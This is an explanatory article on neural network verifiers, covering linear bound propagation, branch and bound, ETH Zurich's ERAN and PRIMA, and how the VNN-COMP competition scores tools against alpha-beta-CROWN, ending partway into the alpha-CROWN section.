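# ETH Zurich's neural network verifiers and alpha-beta-CROWN in the VNN-COMP competitions

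## What does a neural network verifier prove, and how does VNN-COMP compare verifiers?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, is a yearly contest between such programs. It began in 2020, and its seventh edition took place in Lisbon in July 2026.

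Researchers at ETH Zurich entered a verifier named ERAN in 2020 and 2021 and another, MN-BaB, in 2022. A group from several American universities built alpha-beta-CROWN, which runs mostly on graphics processors (GPUs). *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that alpha-beta-CROWN came first in 2021 and 2022, with ERAN in contention for third in 2021 and MN-BaB second in 2022. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists alpha-beta-CROWN first again. Interpreting these rankings requires knowing what the verifiers prove and how the organisers turn proofs into points.

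### Robustness, soundness and completeness

The most familiar property in the field is the local robustness of an image classifier. The classifier takes an image x, which is a list of pixel values, and computes one score per class; the class with the highest score is its prediction. Changes to the pixels that a person would hardly notice can flip that prediction. Local robustness rules this out around one image. Fix the image x, its class t and a radius ε. The network N is locally robust at x if

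N(x′)ₜ > N(x′)ᵢ for every other class i and every image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε.

Each pixel may change independently, so the allowed images form a box centred on x. The property is local, so a proof for one photograph of a road sign does not apply to the next. Other properties also pair a condition on the inputs with a condition that the outputs must then satisfy. One example is a rule about which turns a collision-avoidance network may advise.

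Running the network on samples from the box cannot prove such a property because there are too many possible inputs. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, illustrate this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. Even if each pixel can take only two values, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images. An adversarial attack, which follows the network's gradients towards a misclassified image, is a much better way to find a counterexample than sampling. Most verifiers run one first, but a failed attack does not prove that the property holds.

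A verifier therefore returns one of three results: a proof that the property holds, a counterexample (an allowed input that violates the property), or "unknown". A verifier is *sound* if it never reports that a property holds when the property is false. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every problem in its class with a proof or a counterexample. An *incomplete* verifier may return "unknown" no matter how long it runs.

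*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the difference between complete and incomplete verifiers in terms of minimisation. Let f be the margin by which the correct class beats a rival class, and f\* the smallest value of f in the box. The property holds against that rival exactly when f\* is positive. A complete verifier can always determine the sign of f\*. An incomplete one computes a lower bound on f\*. If the bound is positive, so is f\*, which proves the property against that rival. If the bound is negative, f\* may have either sign, so the bound is too loose to decide whether the property holds.

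Some verifiers give up completeness because exact verification can take too much computation, and the difficulty comes from the activation function. Most networks in VNN-COMP use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph is two straight pieces that meet at zero. If a verifier could determine that each neuron's input keeps the same sign throughout the box, it could treat the network as a single linear function and easily find its minimum. When n neurons have inputs of uncertain sign, it may have to consider as many as 2ⁿ linear pieces. The exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method settles every case in polynomial time. Zhang, Weng and colleagues noted in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could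 take several hours to check one example on a network of 300 neurons.

### Bounding a network with straight lines

Linear bound propagation avoids the 2ⁿ pieces by replacing each kink with straight lines that are certain to enclose it. Suppose the verifier already knows that a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron's output h equals z throughout the box. If u ≤ 0, the output is zero. Both cases are exact. The remaining neurons, with l < 0 < u, are *unstable*, and for these the verifier uses an upper line

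h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, with value 0 at z = l and u at z = u. The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above the line. For the lower bound, h ≥ λz holds for any λ between 0 and 1. The usual rule picks either λ = 0 or λ = 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. This gives λ = 0 when the interval extends at least as far below zero as above it, and λ = 1 otherwise. The region between the lines is called a *relaxation* of the neuron because it contains every input-output pair the neuron can produce, along with some it can't.

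The second ingredient is backward substitution. Suppose the verifier needs an upper bound on a quantity late in the network, such as a weighted sum of neuron outputs.

1. It replaces each output h by a line in z: the upper line where h has a positive weight, the lower line where the weight is negative. Each replacement can only raise the total, so the result is still an upper bound.
2. Each z is itself a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer, plus a constant. The verifier substitutes that sum, which loses nothing.
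3. It repeats both steps, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain in the expression.
4. It then sets each input to the top of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the bottom if negative. For a box of radius ε around x, this gives the value of the expression at x plus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients.

The verifier computes lower bounds the same way, with the two lines exchanged. Since each neuron's lines depend on its l and u, the verifier must run the procedure for the second layer's neurons, then the third's, and so on, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the network's depth. The procedure still takes little compute because it consists almost entirely of matrix products, which a GPU does well, and never calls an external optimisation solver.

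Carrying the expression all the way to the inputs preserves the connections between neurons that share inputs. In the small network that Singh and colleagues use to explain their method, the two output scores have the ranges [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. These overlap, so from the ranges alone the first score could be as much as 1 below the second. When the verifier bounds the difference of the two scores as one expression, a neuron that feeds both of them cancels out, and the difference is at least 1, which proves that the network is robust. An unstable neuron has two natural lower lines, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, and keeping both would in principle be better because it preserves more information. But Singh and colleagues point out that repeated substitution would then give an expression with p positively weighted neurons 2ᵖ lower bounds.

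The two rival groups published this procedure within a few months of each other, Zhang and colleagues in 2018 as CROWN, and Singh and colleagues at ETH in January 2019 as DeepPoly. Singh and colleagues described it in terms of abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis, but on ReLU networks the arithmetic is the same. Balauca, Müller and colleagues, most of them at ETH, call DeepPoly "mathematically identical" to CROWN in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), and *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) attributes the same adaptive choice of lower line to both. The minor differences are that the papers draw different lines for curved activation functions such as the sigmoid, and that DeepPoly accounts for floating-point rounding errors. Because both groups started with the same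 central bound, the later gap between ERAN and alpha-beta-CROWN must come from what each group built around it.

### A proof that fails, and how splitting repairs it

The first layers of Singh and colleagues' example are enough to show where linear bounds fall short. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1]. Two neurons receive

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂,

and output h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂). Take as the property to prove that h₁ + h₂ < 2.5 for all allowed inputs.

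The property is true. If both neurons are active, the sum is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is active, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, again at most 2. If neither is active, the sum is zero. So the true maximum is 2, reached at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.

Now the linear bounds. Both z₁ and z₂ range over [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable, and the upper line for each is 2(z + 2)/4, or z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines and substituting back gives

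h₁ + h₂ ≤ z₁/2 + z₂/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The bound of 3 is tighter than the 4 obtained by adding the separate maxima of h₁ and h₂, but it is not below 2.5, so the proof fails. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, the second neuron receives 0 and outputs 0, yet its upper line allows an output of 1. The relaxation treats each neuron separately, so it allows combinations of h₁ and h₂ that no input produces. More computing time or an exact solver would not help, because the same relaxation would still allow these combinations. An incomplete verifier that stops at these bounds returns "unknown".

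*Branch and bound* is the standard way out. The verifier divides the unsettled problem into cases, bounds each case separately, and keeps dividing the ones that remain open. In a *neuron split*, the cases are the two possible signs of one unstable neuron's input, and within each case that neuron is exactly linear. Here the verifier can begin with z₁:

| Case | Upper bound on h₁ + h₂ | Maximum over the box | Outcome |
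|---|---|---|---|
| No split | x₁ + 2 | 3 | open |
| z₁ < 0 | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 | proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 | 3 | open |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 | proved |

When z₁ is negative, h₁ is 0 and the one remaining relaxation is tight enough. Otherwise, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits that case again on z₂. The resulting three cases cover every input, and each has a bound of 2, which proves the property. If the requirement had been h₁ + h₂ < 1.9, the last row would have led to a counterexample, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.

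The same argument explains why branch and bound can be complete. Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each case and the relaxation is exact. However, the number of cases can double with every neuron. The example needed three of a possible four, but a network with a thousand unstable neurons is infeasible to verify this way unless the verifier can settle nearly all the cases early. Whether it finishes in a reasonable time depends on how tight the bounds are, how fast it computes them and which neuron it splits next.

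A split adds a condition on the inputs, such as x₁ + x₂ < 0, but plain bound propagation does not use this condition and maximises over the whole box. This causes no problem in the table. In general, as Wang and colleagues explain, it loosens the bounds and can prevent the verifier from detecting that a case contains no inputs, which makes the method incomplete without an extra, computationally heavy check.

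The other common form of branching is an *input split*, which cuts the input box itself. In the example, restricting x₁ to [−1, 0] narrows the ranges of z₁ and z₂, and redrawing the upper lines lowers the bound to 4/3. The other half, with x₁ in [0, 1], gives 8/3, which is still too high, but cutting it at 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, which completes the proof with three boxes. This is easy with two inputs, but with the thousands of pixels in an image, the number of boxes becomes unmanageable. A verifier can also reduce the slack without splitting, by adding inequalities that bound h₁ and h₂ jointly, which was ERAN's speciality.

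### From proofs to points

In VNN-COMP, verifiers compete on problems of this sort. Each problem, called an *instance*, consists of one network, one property and one time limit. A *benchmark* is a set of related instances that the organisers score together, such as a hundred images for one digit classifier. The time limits within a benchmark normally add up to no more than six hours, so its proposer can choose six instances of an hour each or a hundred of 3.6 minutes. In 2026, the regular track included the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, which came to 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. The networks ranged from synthetic test cases with about a hundred parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. The remaining benchmarks went into a smaller extended track with its own ranking.

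Every verifier gets the same problems, with networks stored in ONNX files and properties in VNN-LIB files. A VNN-LIB file specifies a property by describing a counterexample to it. For the two-neuron network, with output y = h₁ + h₂, the file would contain −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2.5. If no input satisfies all of these constraints, the property holds and the correct answer is "unsat". If some input does, the property is violated and the correct answer is "sat". For robustness, the file lists the cases in which another class gets the highest score.

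In the first edition each team ran its own verifier on its own machine, which made the results hard to compare. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes the system used from 2021, in which the organisers run all the tools themselves on rented Amazon cloud computers of roughly equal cost. Each team picks the type of machine that suits its program. In 2026 the options were a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, one with 32 and a modern GPU, and one with eight and an older GPU. Ten of the 13 tools ran on the second type. Equal cost is a sensible standard, but the hardware still differs, and a program that needs both a strong processor and a strong GPU has to compromise. Developers supply scripts that install their tool and run it without human help. On the VNN-COMP site, the organisers also ask benchmark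 proposers for a way to generate instances from a random seed, so that teams cannot tune their tools to the exact problems in the final.

Under the 2026 rules, a correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A timeout, a crash or "unknown" earns nothing, and an incorrect answer loses 150 points, as many as 15 correct answers earn. Returning "unknown" is therefore better than guessing. Speed matters only because the tool must finish within the time limit. Earlier editions used different penalties, and the first ones also gave a bonus to the fastest tools.

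The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, and the organisers check the claim by running the network on that input. They have no comparable check for a proof, so a tool that wrongly reports that a property holds loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues count at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools in the regular track.

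Points from different benchmarks are not directly comparable, because a benchmark may have 12 instances or more than a thousand. The organisers therefore normalise them:

benchmark score = 100 × (the tool's points) / (the best tool's points on that benchmark).

The overall score is the sum of the benchmark scores. A benchmark named ACAS Xu makes a convenient example. Its 186 instances concern 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. In 2026 alpha-beta-CROWN and two other tools solved all of them, each within a limit of 116 seconds, and so set the maximum at 186 × 10 = 1,860 points. Two further tools, NeuralSAT from George Mason University and nnenum from Stony Brook University, each solved 183, but nnenum also gave one wrong answer:

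| Tool | Correct | Wrong | Points | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 186 | 0 | 1,860 | 100.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 183 | 0 | 1,830 | 98.4 |
| nnenum | 183 | 1 | 1,830 − 150 = 1,680 | 1,680 / 1,860 = 90.3 |

A tool scores 100 on a benchmark when no other tool earns more points, even if it leaves instances unsolved. On a 2026 benchmark of deliberately hard image classifiers, alpha-beta-CROWN scored 100 after solving 38 of the 60 instances. Normalisation makes an instance in a small benchmark worth far more than one in a large benchmark. NeuralSAT lost 1.6 points of overall score for three missing answers on ACAS Xu. The French verifier PyRAT lost 8.3 for missing one instance of cersyve, a benchmark of 12 instances about safety certificates for control systems.

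## How did ERAN work, and where did it stand in 2020?

ERAN runs increasingly compute-intensive analyses on each instance. It first looks for a counterexample, then attempts a proof with increasingly precise relaxations. Its developers, at ETH Zurich and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, describe this order in Bak and colleagues' report on VNN-COMP 2021. Most verifiers of the time relaxed each neuron separately, but ERAN could also bound several neurons jointly, which gave it much of its precision.

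### From an attack to an exact encoding

The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves an allowed input in small steps towards a violation of the property. Whenever a step leaves the input box, PGD moves the input back to the nearest point inside. If it finds a violation, that input is a counterexample and ERAN stops. In the earlier network, the two neurons receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, with both inputs in [−1, 1], and the property is h₁ + h₂ < 2.5. The true maximum of h₁ + h₂ is 2, so the attack finds nothing and ERAN has to attempt a proof.

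ERAN begins with DeepPoly's linear bounds. By 2021 it computed these on a GPU with a program called GPUPoly, which *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes. In an image network, a neuron often depends on only a small patch of the previous layer, so most coefficients in the substituted expressions are zero, and GPUPoly is designed to skip them. It proved the robustness of a 34-layer network with a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds. GPUPoly computes the bounds faster but does not tighten them, so they still give 3 in the two-neuron example.

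The next step is a linear program (LP) with a variable for every neuron and all the linear inequalities ERAN has derived. A commercial solver, Gurobi, finds the smallest margin they allow. An LP can keep both lower lines of an unstable neuron, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, which backward substitution can't do without the number of cases growing exponentially. Together with the upper line, they form a triangle around the ReLU graph. This doesn't improve the bound in the example, because the slack there comes from the upper lines.

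Tightening the interval [l, u] of a neuron's input shrinks its triangle, which has area −lu/2. Moving l from −2 to −1 halves the area, and moving l up to 0 removes the triangle. ERAN finds tighter intervals by solving further LPs that minimise and maximise the neuron's input. This takes up to two LPs per unstable neuron, and a fully connected network can easily have hundreds of unstable neurons. In the example, the intervals [−2, 2] are already exact, so this step doesn't help either.

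The most expensive step is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). For an unstable neuron, the encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and the constraints

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0, so no impossible outputs remain. If the solver lets a take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe exactly the triangle. Gurobi starts from that relaxation and branches on the values of a, which is equivalent to splitting the neuron inside the solver. With both neurons encoded this way, the example's bound drops to 2 and the property holds. Encoding only h₁ would leave the bound at 3, because the relaxation of h₂ is too loose when z₁ is positive.

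Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, so ERAN often encoded only some neurons exactly and relaxed the rest. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) used MILP on fully connected networks to tighten the intervals in the second ReLU layer, and found that encoding more layers did not scale. On convolutional networks, it encoded some of the neurons in the last one or two fully connected layers.

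ERAN is complete only when it uses the full MILP encoding on piecewise-linear networks, such as ReLU networks. In this mode, a failed proof yields a concrete counterexample. The linear bounds, the LP and the partial MILP are incomplete, and ERAN has no complete mode for curved activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh.

In the 2021 competition, the ERAN team fixed one choice of relaxations for all instances of a benchmark. In Bak and colleagues' report, the team explains that ERAN could therefore run out of time using a relaxation too weak for an instance, when a more computationally intensive one might have settled it within the limit.

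### How PRIMA bounds neurons jointly

In the example, ERAN can avoid the MILP by looking at both neurons together. The absolute values of their inputs satisfy

|z₁| + |z₂| = max(|z₁ + z₂|, |z₁ − z₂|) = max(|2x₁|, |2x₂|) ≤ 2.

ReLU(z) never exceeds |z|, so h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which proves the property without splitting. The separate relaxations do not imply this constraint because it involves both neurons at once.

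*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced constraints of this kind to ERAN with a method called kPoly, which exactly computes the tightest joint relaxation of a small group of ReLUs. This takes so much computation that kPoly first divides a layer into sets of at most five neurons and then forms groups of at most three within each set, according to the final version of *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2022). Most of these groups do not overlap, so kPoly misses most of the dependencies between neurons. PRIMA replaces the exact computation with an approximate one and uses the time saved to handle up to a hundred times as many groups.

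For each layer, PRIMA goes through four steps.

1. It selects overlapping groups of k neurons, usually with k = 3.
2. It bounds the inputs of each group with inequalities on their sums and differences.
3. It computes a joint relaxation of the group's inputs and outputs.
4. It adds the resulting inequalities from all groups to the LP.

PRIMA has to be selective about which neurons it groups, because a layer with 100 unstable neurons contains 161,700 possible groups of three. It sorts the neurons by the size of their separate relaxations and partitions them into sets, then limits how many neurons any two groups in a set may share. If two groups may share only one neuron, no pair of neurons can occur in more than one group, which leaves at most 1,650 groups. Allowing more overlap captures more dependencies but makes the LP larger.

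In the second step, ERAN uses DeepPoly or GPUPoly to bound expressions such as z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ + z₃. Each input can have coefficient 1, −1 or 0, so a group of k neurons has 3ᵏ − 1 such bounds, or 26 for a group of three. The true set of possible inputs may have a more complicated shape, but computing it would take too long. In the example, the eight bounds for two neurons are exact and describe a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2).

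The third step is the core of the method. PRIMA cuts the diamond along z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, so that both ReLUs are linear in each quarter. It then brings in the outputs one at a time, and each time merges neighbouring pieces into their *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains both. Take h₂ first. In the left half of the diamond, where z₁ ≤ 0, the upper quarter has h₂ = z₂ and the lower quarter has h₂ = 0. Their hull satisfies

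h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1.

The right half is the mirror image:

h₂ ≤ (z₂ − z₁)/2 + 1.

Next comes h₁, which is 0 in the left half and z₁ in the right half. Adding it to each inequality gives the same result on both sides,

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1,

so the hull of the two halves satisfies it too. The sum of the two separate upper lines was (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2, which is higher by exactly 1. Substituting the inputs now gives x₁ + 1 ≤ 2. Müller and colleagues work through almost the same pair of neurons, with z₂ capped at 1.2, and arrive at the same joint inequality.

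Adding one output at a time matters because computing a convex hull takes much longer as the number of dimensions grows. The joint relaxation of k neurons has 2k dimensions, one for each input and output. One can describe such a shape by its corners or by the inequalities that enclose it. Merging two shapes is easy with corners, since the result is the hull of all their corners, but the LP requires inequalities. Exact conversion between the two descriptions takes time that grows exponentially with the dimension.

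PRIMA makes the conversion approximate with a technique from computational geometry. Every convex shape that surrounds the origin has a *dual*, in which each inequality of the original becomes a corner and each corner becomes an inequality. Finding the hull of two shapes then means finding where their duals intersect. PRIMA draws a line from each corner of one dual that lies inside the other to each corner that lies outside, and records the point where the line first crosses the boundary. It then swaps the two duals, repeats the process and pools the points. This may miss some corners of the intersection, but the approximation is still sound, because a missing corner in the dual means a missing or looser inequality in the original. The relaxation may therefore be larger than necessary, but it can't exclude a real behaviour of the network.

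Müller and colleagues prove that the result is exact in up to three dimensions. For shapes with n_v corners and n_a inequalities, the running time grows at worst roughly as n_v·n_a⁴, rather than exponentially with the dimension. For a group of four ReLUs, computing the exact hull takes several minutes, while PRIMA takes less than 50 milliseconds.

A separate test measured how much precision the approximation loses, using about 400 groups of three neurons in a small fully connected network on one MNIST image. PRIMA's hulls were only a few per cent larger in volume than the exact ones, and it computed them 200 times faster on average. Both kinds had about a third of the volume of the separate triangles. On 100 images, PRIMA's hulls also produced a quarter as many inequalities as the exact ones, so the LP solver finished sooner. PRIMA proved the same number of images in an eighth of the total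 running time. Müller and colleagues also found that many groups of three worked better than fewer, larger groups.

### What the extra precision achieved

The main experiments measure how many of the first 1,000 test images each method can prove robust. They use the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. The names 5×100 and 8×200 give the number of hidden layers and the neurons in each. The other networks are convolutional, and the largest of them, a ResNet, has about 107,000 neurons. The table gives the number of images proved robust, the average time per image, and an upper limit on the number any verifier could prove. Beta-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method at the core of alpha-beta-CROWN, did not yet support the fully connected networks.

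| Network | Training | Upper limit | kPoly | PRIMA | Beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | normal | 842 | 441 (307 s) | 510 (159 s) | – |
| MNIST 8×200 | normal | 911 | 506 (464 s) | 624 (395 s) | – |
| MNIST ConvBig | provable | 804 | 736 (40 s) | 775 (11 s) | 773 (144 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | adversarial | 482 | 399 (86 s) | 446 (13 s) | 462 (26 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | adversarial | 613 | 459 (346 s) | 483 (176 s) | 493 (164 s) |
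| CIFAR-10 ResNet | provable | 290 | 245 (91 s) | 249 (64 s) | 249 (31 s) |

The gains are largest on the normally trained networks. On MNIST 5×100, DeepPoly alone verifies about 16% of the images in very little time. kPoly raises this to 44%, and PRIMA reaches 51% in half kPoly's running time. On each of the four normally trained networks, PRIMA verifies between 44 and 96 more images than the better of kPoly and OptC2V, a competing method that relaxes each ReLU together with the layer before it. PRIMA also uses tightened intervals and some MILP on these networks, so its gains don't come only from the joint constraints.

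The gap between the number of images an incomplete method proves and the upper limit is the number it leaves undecided. For PRIMA on 5×100, that gap is 332 images. It is much smaller on the MNIST ConvBig network, whose developers used *provable training*, which adjusts a network during training so that simple relaxations work well on it. ConvBig is also the least accurate of the MNIST classifiers compared. Networks with adversarial training, which uses attacked images, fall somewhere between these two networks.

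PRIMA's results against Beta-CROWN are mixed. PRIMA proves slightly more on MNIST ConvBig in less than a tenth of the time, but Beta-CROWN proves more on two of the three CIFAR-10 networks and takes half as long on the third. On two more CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 images each, PRIMA proves 57 to Beta-CROWN's 43 on one, in 88 seconds instead of 220, and 43 to Beta-CROWN's 46 on the other. Müller and colleagues attribute much of PRIMA's running time to its LP solver, which runs on the CPU, while Beta-CROWN does its optimisation on the GPU. They suggest combining the two approaches, which ETH's MN-BaB later did.

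These times also matter in VNN-COMP, where a benchmark with 100 instances allows about 216 seconds for each. PRIMA's average on 5×100 would be within that limit, at least on the 20-core server that Müller and colleagues used, but its average of 395 seconds on 8×200 is nearly twice the limit.

kPoly's approach was not practical for curved activation functions, because computing an exact hull for three tanh neurons can take minutes, compared with 10 milliseconds for PRIMA. Müller and colleagues therefore compared PRIMA with DeepPoly, using 100 MNIST images per network. The largest gain for tanh was on a network with 900 neurons, where PRIMA proved 52 images and DeepPoly 18. The largest for sigmoid was on a network with 1,200 neurons, where PRIMA proved 73 and DeepPoly 43. Müller and colleagues chose settings in which DeepPoly would prove fewer than half of the images, which left room for improvement.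 PRIMA also took much longer, at 183 seconds per image on the tanh network compared with 0.4 for DeepPoly.

The paper's headline figures give these gains as a share of all the images tested. The first version reports gains of up to 14% for ReLU networks, 30% for sigmoid and 34% for tanh, and the final version raises the ReLU figure to 20%. The increase is often much larger relative to what the earlier method could prove, and was nearly threefold on the tanh network.

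Müller and colleagues also applied PRIMA to a network with more than 100,000 neurons and 27 million connections that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. For this network, the verifier computes the range of angles that the network could output when every pixel changes slightly, rather than proving that a class stays the same. With changes of up to 2/255 of the pixel range, GPUPoly's certified range was 19.63° wide on average, and PRIMA reduced it to 16.54°. With changes of up to 1/255, PRIMA barely improved the largest certified steering error, from an average of 10.35° to 10.17°, and took 130 seconds per image, compared with 1.55 for GPUPoly.

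### Protection against rounding errors

All of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. The 32-bit number format keeps about seven significant digits and the 64-bit format about sixteen, and every layer of a network adds up many products. If a verifier computes a lower bound of 0.000001 on the margin, the exact value of the same expression may be slightly below zero. The verifier would then report the property as proved when it has not been. The network also rounds when it runs, adding another source of error.

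ERAN used *floating-point-sound* arithmetic to prevent this. With such arithmetic, rounding errors can only make lower bounds too low and upper bounds too high. In Bak and colleagues' report, the ERAN team says that this arithmetic takes four times as many operations, and that ERAN computes with 64-bit numbers, which some GPUs process up to 16 times more slowly than 32-bit numbers. Together, these can make a computation up to 64 times slower than it would be with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

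The protection does not cover the LP solver, Gurobi, which uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic and accepts tiny violations of its constraints. The guarantee therefore covers proofs that DeepPoly's bounds complete on their own, but not proofs that rely on the LP or the MILP. Most of the hardest instances need the LP or the MILP. Still, ERAN was the only one of the 12 tools in the 2021 report with this protection. Alpha-beta-CROWN used ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. ERAN's safer arithmetic made it slower, and the competition's scoring rules gave no credit for it.

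### The unranked edition of 2020

VNN-COMP started as part of a workshop at the 2020 conference on Computer-Aided Verification. According to the workshop's page, VNN20 (2020), the organisers modelled it on ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for control-system verifiers that groups entries by type of problem. They had planned to meet in Los Angeles but held the workshop online on 21 July because of the pandemic. *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, 2020) lists 18 groups that had intended to enter.

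Eight of the 18 groups took part: ERAN, MIPVerify from MIT, nnenum from Stony Brook, NNV from Vanderbilt, Oval from Oxford, PeregriNN from the University of California, and Venus and VeriNet from Imperial College London. Alpha-beta-CROWN did not enter that year. The auto_LiRPA team, whose library alpha-beta-CROWN later ran on, was one of the ten groups that did not take part.

The five benchmarks fell into three categories:

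| Category | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fully connected networks with ReLU | ACAS Xu, MNIST |
| Fully connected networks with sigmoid and tanh | MNIST |
| Convolutional networks | MNIST, CIFAR-10 |

The largest network had 855,600 parameters. Only one team entered all three categories, and the average tool ran on three of the five benchmarks.

The organisers declared no winner in 2020. In their table of participants, Brix and colleagues give ERAN's place for 2021 but mark every 2020 entrant, including ERAN, with only a tick. They cite the original 2020 report as a project on Overleaf, an online document editor, rather than as a published paper. Most of what they add about results concerns hardware. Teams that described their own tools give more specific accounts.

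The clearest of these concerns ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance benchmark with 186 instances. Six tools submitted results on it. Bak states in the documentation for nnenum that it was the only tool to verify all the instances, each in under 10 seconds. *nnenum*, a later paper on the tool, adds that it was sometimes orders of magnitude faster than its competitors. ERAN therefore did not verify every instance. nnenum combines fast relaxations with neuron splits spread over many processor cores, which suited the benchmark's small networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. When researchers first published the benchmark in 2017, some instances took days and others remained unsolved.

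The results on the image benchmarks are less clear. Bak describes nnenum as one of the best tools on MNIST and CIFAR-10. SAIL, the research group at Imperial College, wrote that Venus and VeriNet were both among the top performers on several benchmarks. Both statements can be true because nobody had defined "best", and a tool could lead in instances solved, in speed, or on one network out of several. ERAN certainly took part, but neither Bak nor SAIL gives its position, so these sources do not show whether it led or trailed in any image category.

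Even a complete table of each team's results would not give a fair ranking, because the teams used their own computers, which had between 4 and 40 processors and between 16 and 756 gigabytes of memory. A search that takes 20 minutes on four processors would take two minutes on 40 if the work divided perfectly, so under a five-minute limit the same program would fail on the first machine and succeed on the second. Dividing the times by the number of processors would not correct for this, because some algorithms use extra processors well and others hardly at all.

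Averages are also hard to compare because a tool that ran only on the two benchmarks it handled best could have a higher average than one that attempted all five. A ranking would need a rule for missing entries, and the 2020 edition had none. It also had no common format for properties (nnenum, for example, read them from Python scripts), so each team had to translate the problems for its own tool. A translation mistake could make an instance easier or harder without anyone noticing.

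ERAN's 2020 results came from an earlier design than the one that competed in 2021. Brix and colleagues note that every team used only CPUs in 2020, so ERAN ran without GPUPoly. PRIMA did not appear until 2021. The organisers reran one CIFAR-10 benchmark from 2020 as an unscored extra in 2021 and 2022. By 2022 the tools had solved nearly all of it, which left little room to measure further progress.

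## How did alpha-beta-CROWN win in 2021, and where did ERAN fall behind?

ERAN and alpha-beta-CROWN started from the same linear bounds. ERAN tightened them with linear and mixed-integer programs, solved on the CPU. The alpha-beta-CROWN team, from Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Columbia and UCLA, kept each bound fast to compute and made up for its looseness by splitting the problem into many cases on a GPU. This required software that could bound many kinds of network, a better choice of lower lines (the "alpha" in the name) and a way to use the conditions that splits introduce (the "beta").

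### Linear bounds for many kinds of network

Most early programs for linear bound propagation handled plain networks, in which each layer feeds only the next. Other architectures needed a new derivation and new code. A residual network (ResNet), for example, also adds a layer's output to the output of a later layer, so backward substitution has to follow both paths and combine the results.

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a library that removed most of this work. It treats a network as a graph of elementary operations, such as matrix products, additions and ReLUs, and has one rule for each type of operation. Each rule replaces the operation's output with a linear bound in its inputs. The library applies these rules backwards from the network's output. If several later operations use the same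 value, it processes all of them and adds up their coefficients for that value before continuing. A new architecture needs no new derivation as long as the library has a rule for each of its operations.

auto_LiRPA runs in PyTorch, a common framework for building neural networks, which computes gradients automatically. Its bounds are differentiable, so PyTorch can work out how a small change in any parameter would move them. Xu, Shi and colleagues used this mainly for training: they adjusted the weights of image classifiers and language models so that the bounds could prove more. A verifier can't change the network's weights, but it can change the parameters of the relaxation. ETH's GPUPoly was less suited to this. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, point out that its specialised GPU code makes gradients hard to obtain.

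### Alpha: choosing the lower line by gradient

Xu, Zhang and colleagues use α for the slope of an unstable neuron's lower line, and α can take any value from 0 to 1. CROWN usually picks 0 or 1 by comparing areas, but the best slope also depends on how later layers use the neuron's output.

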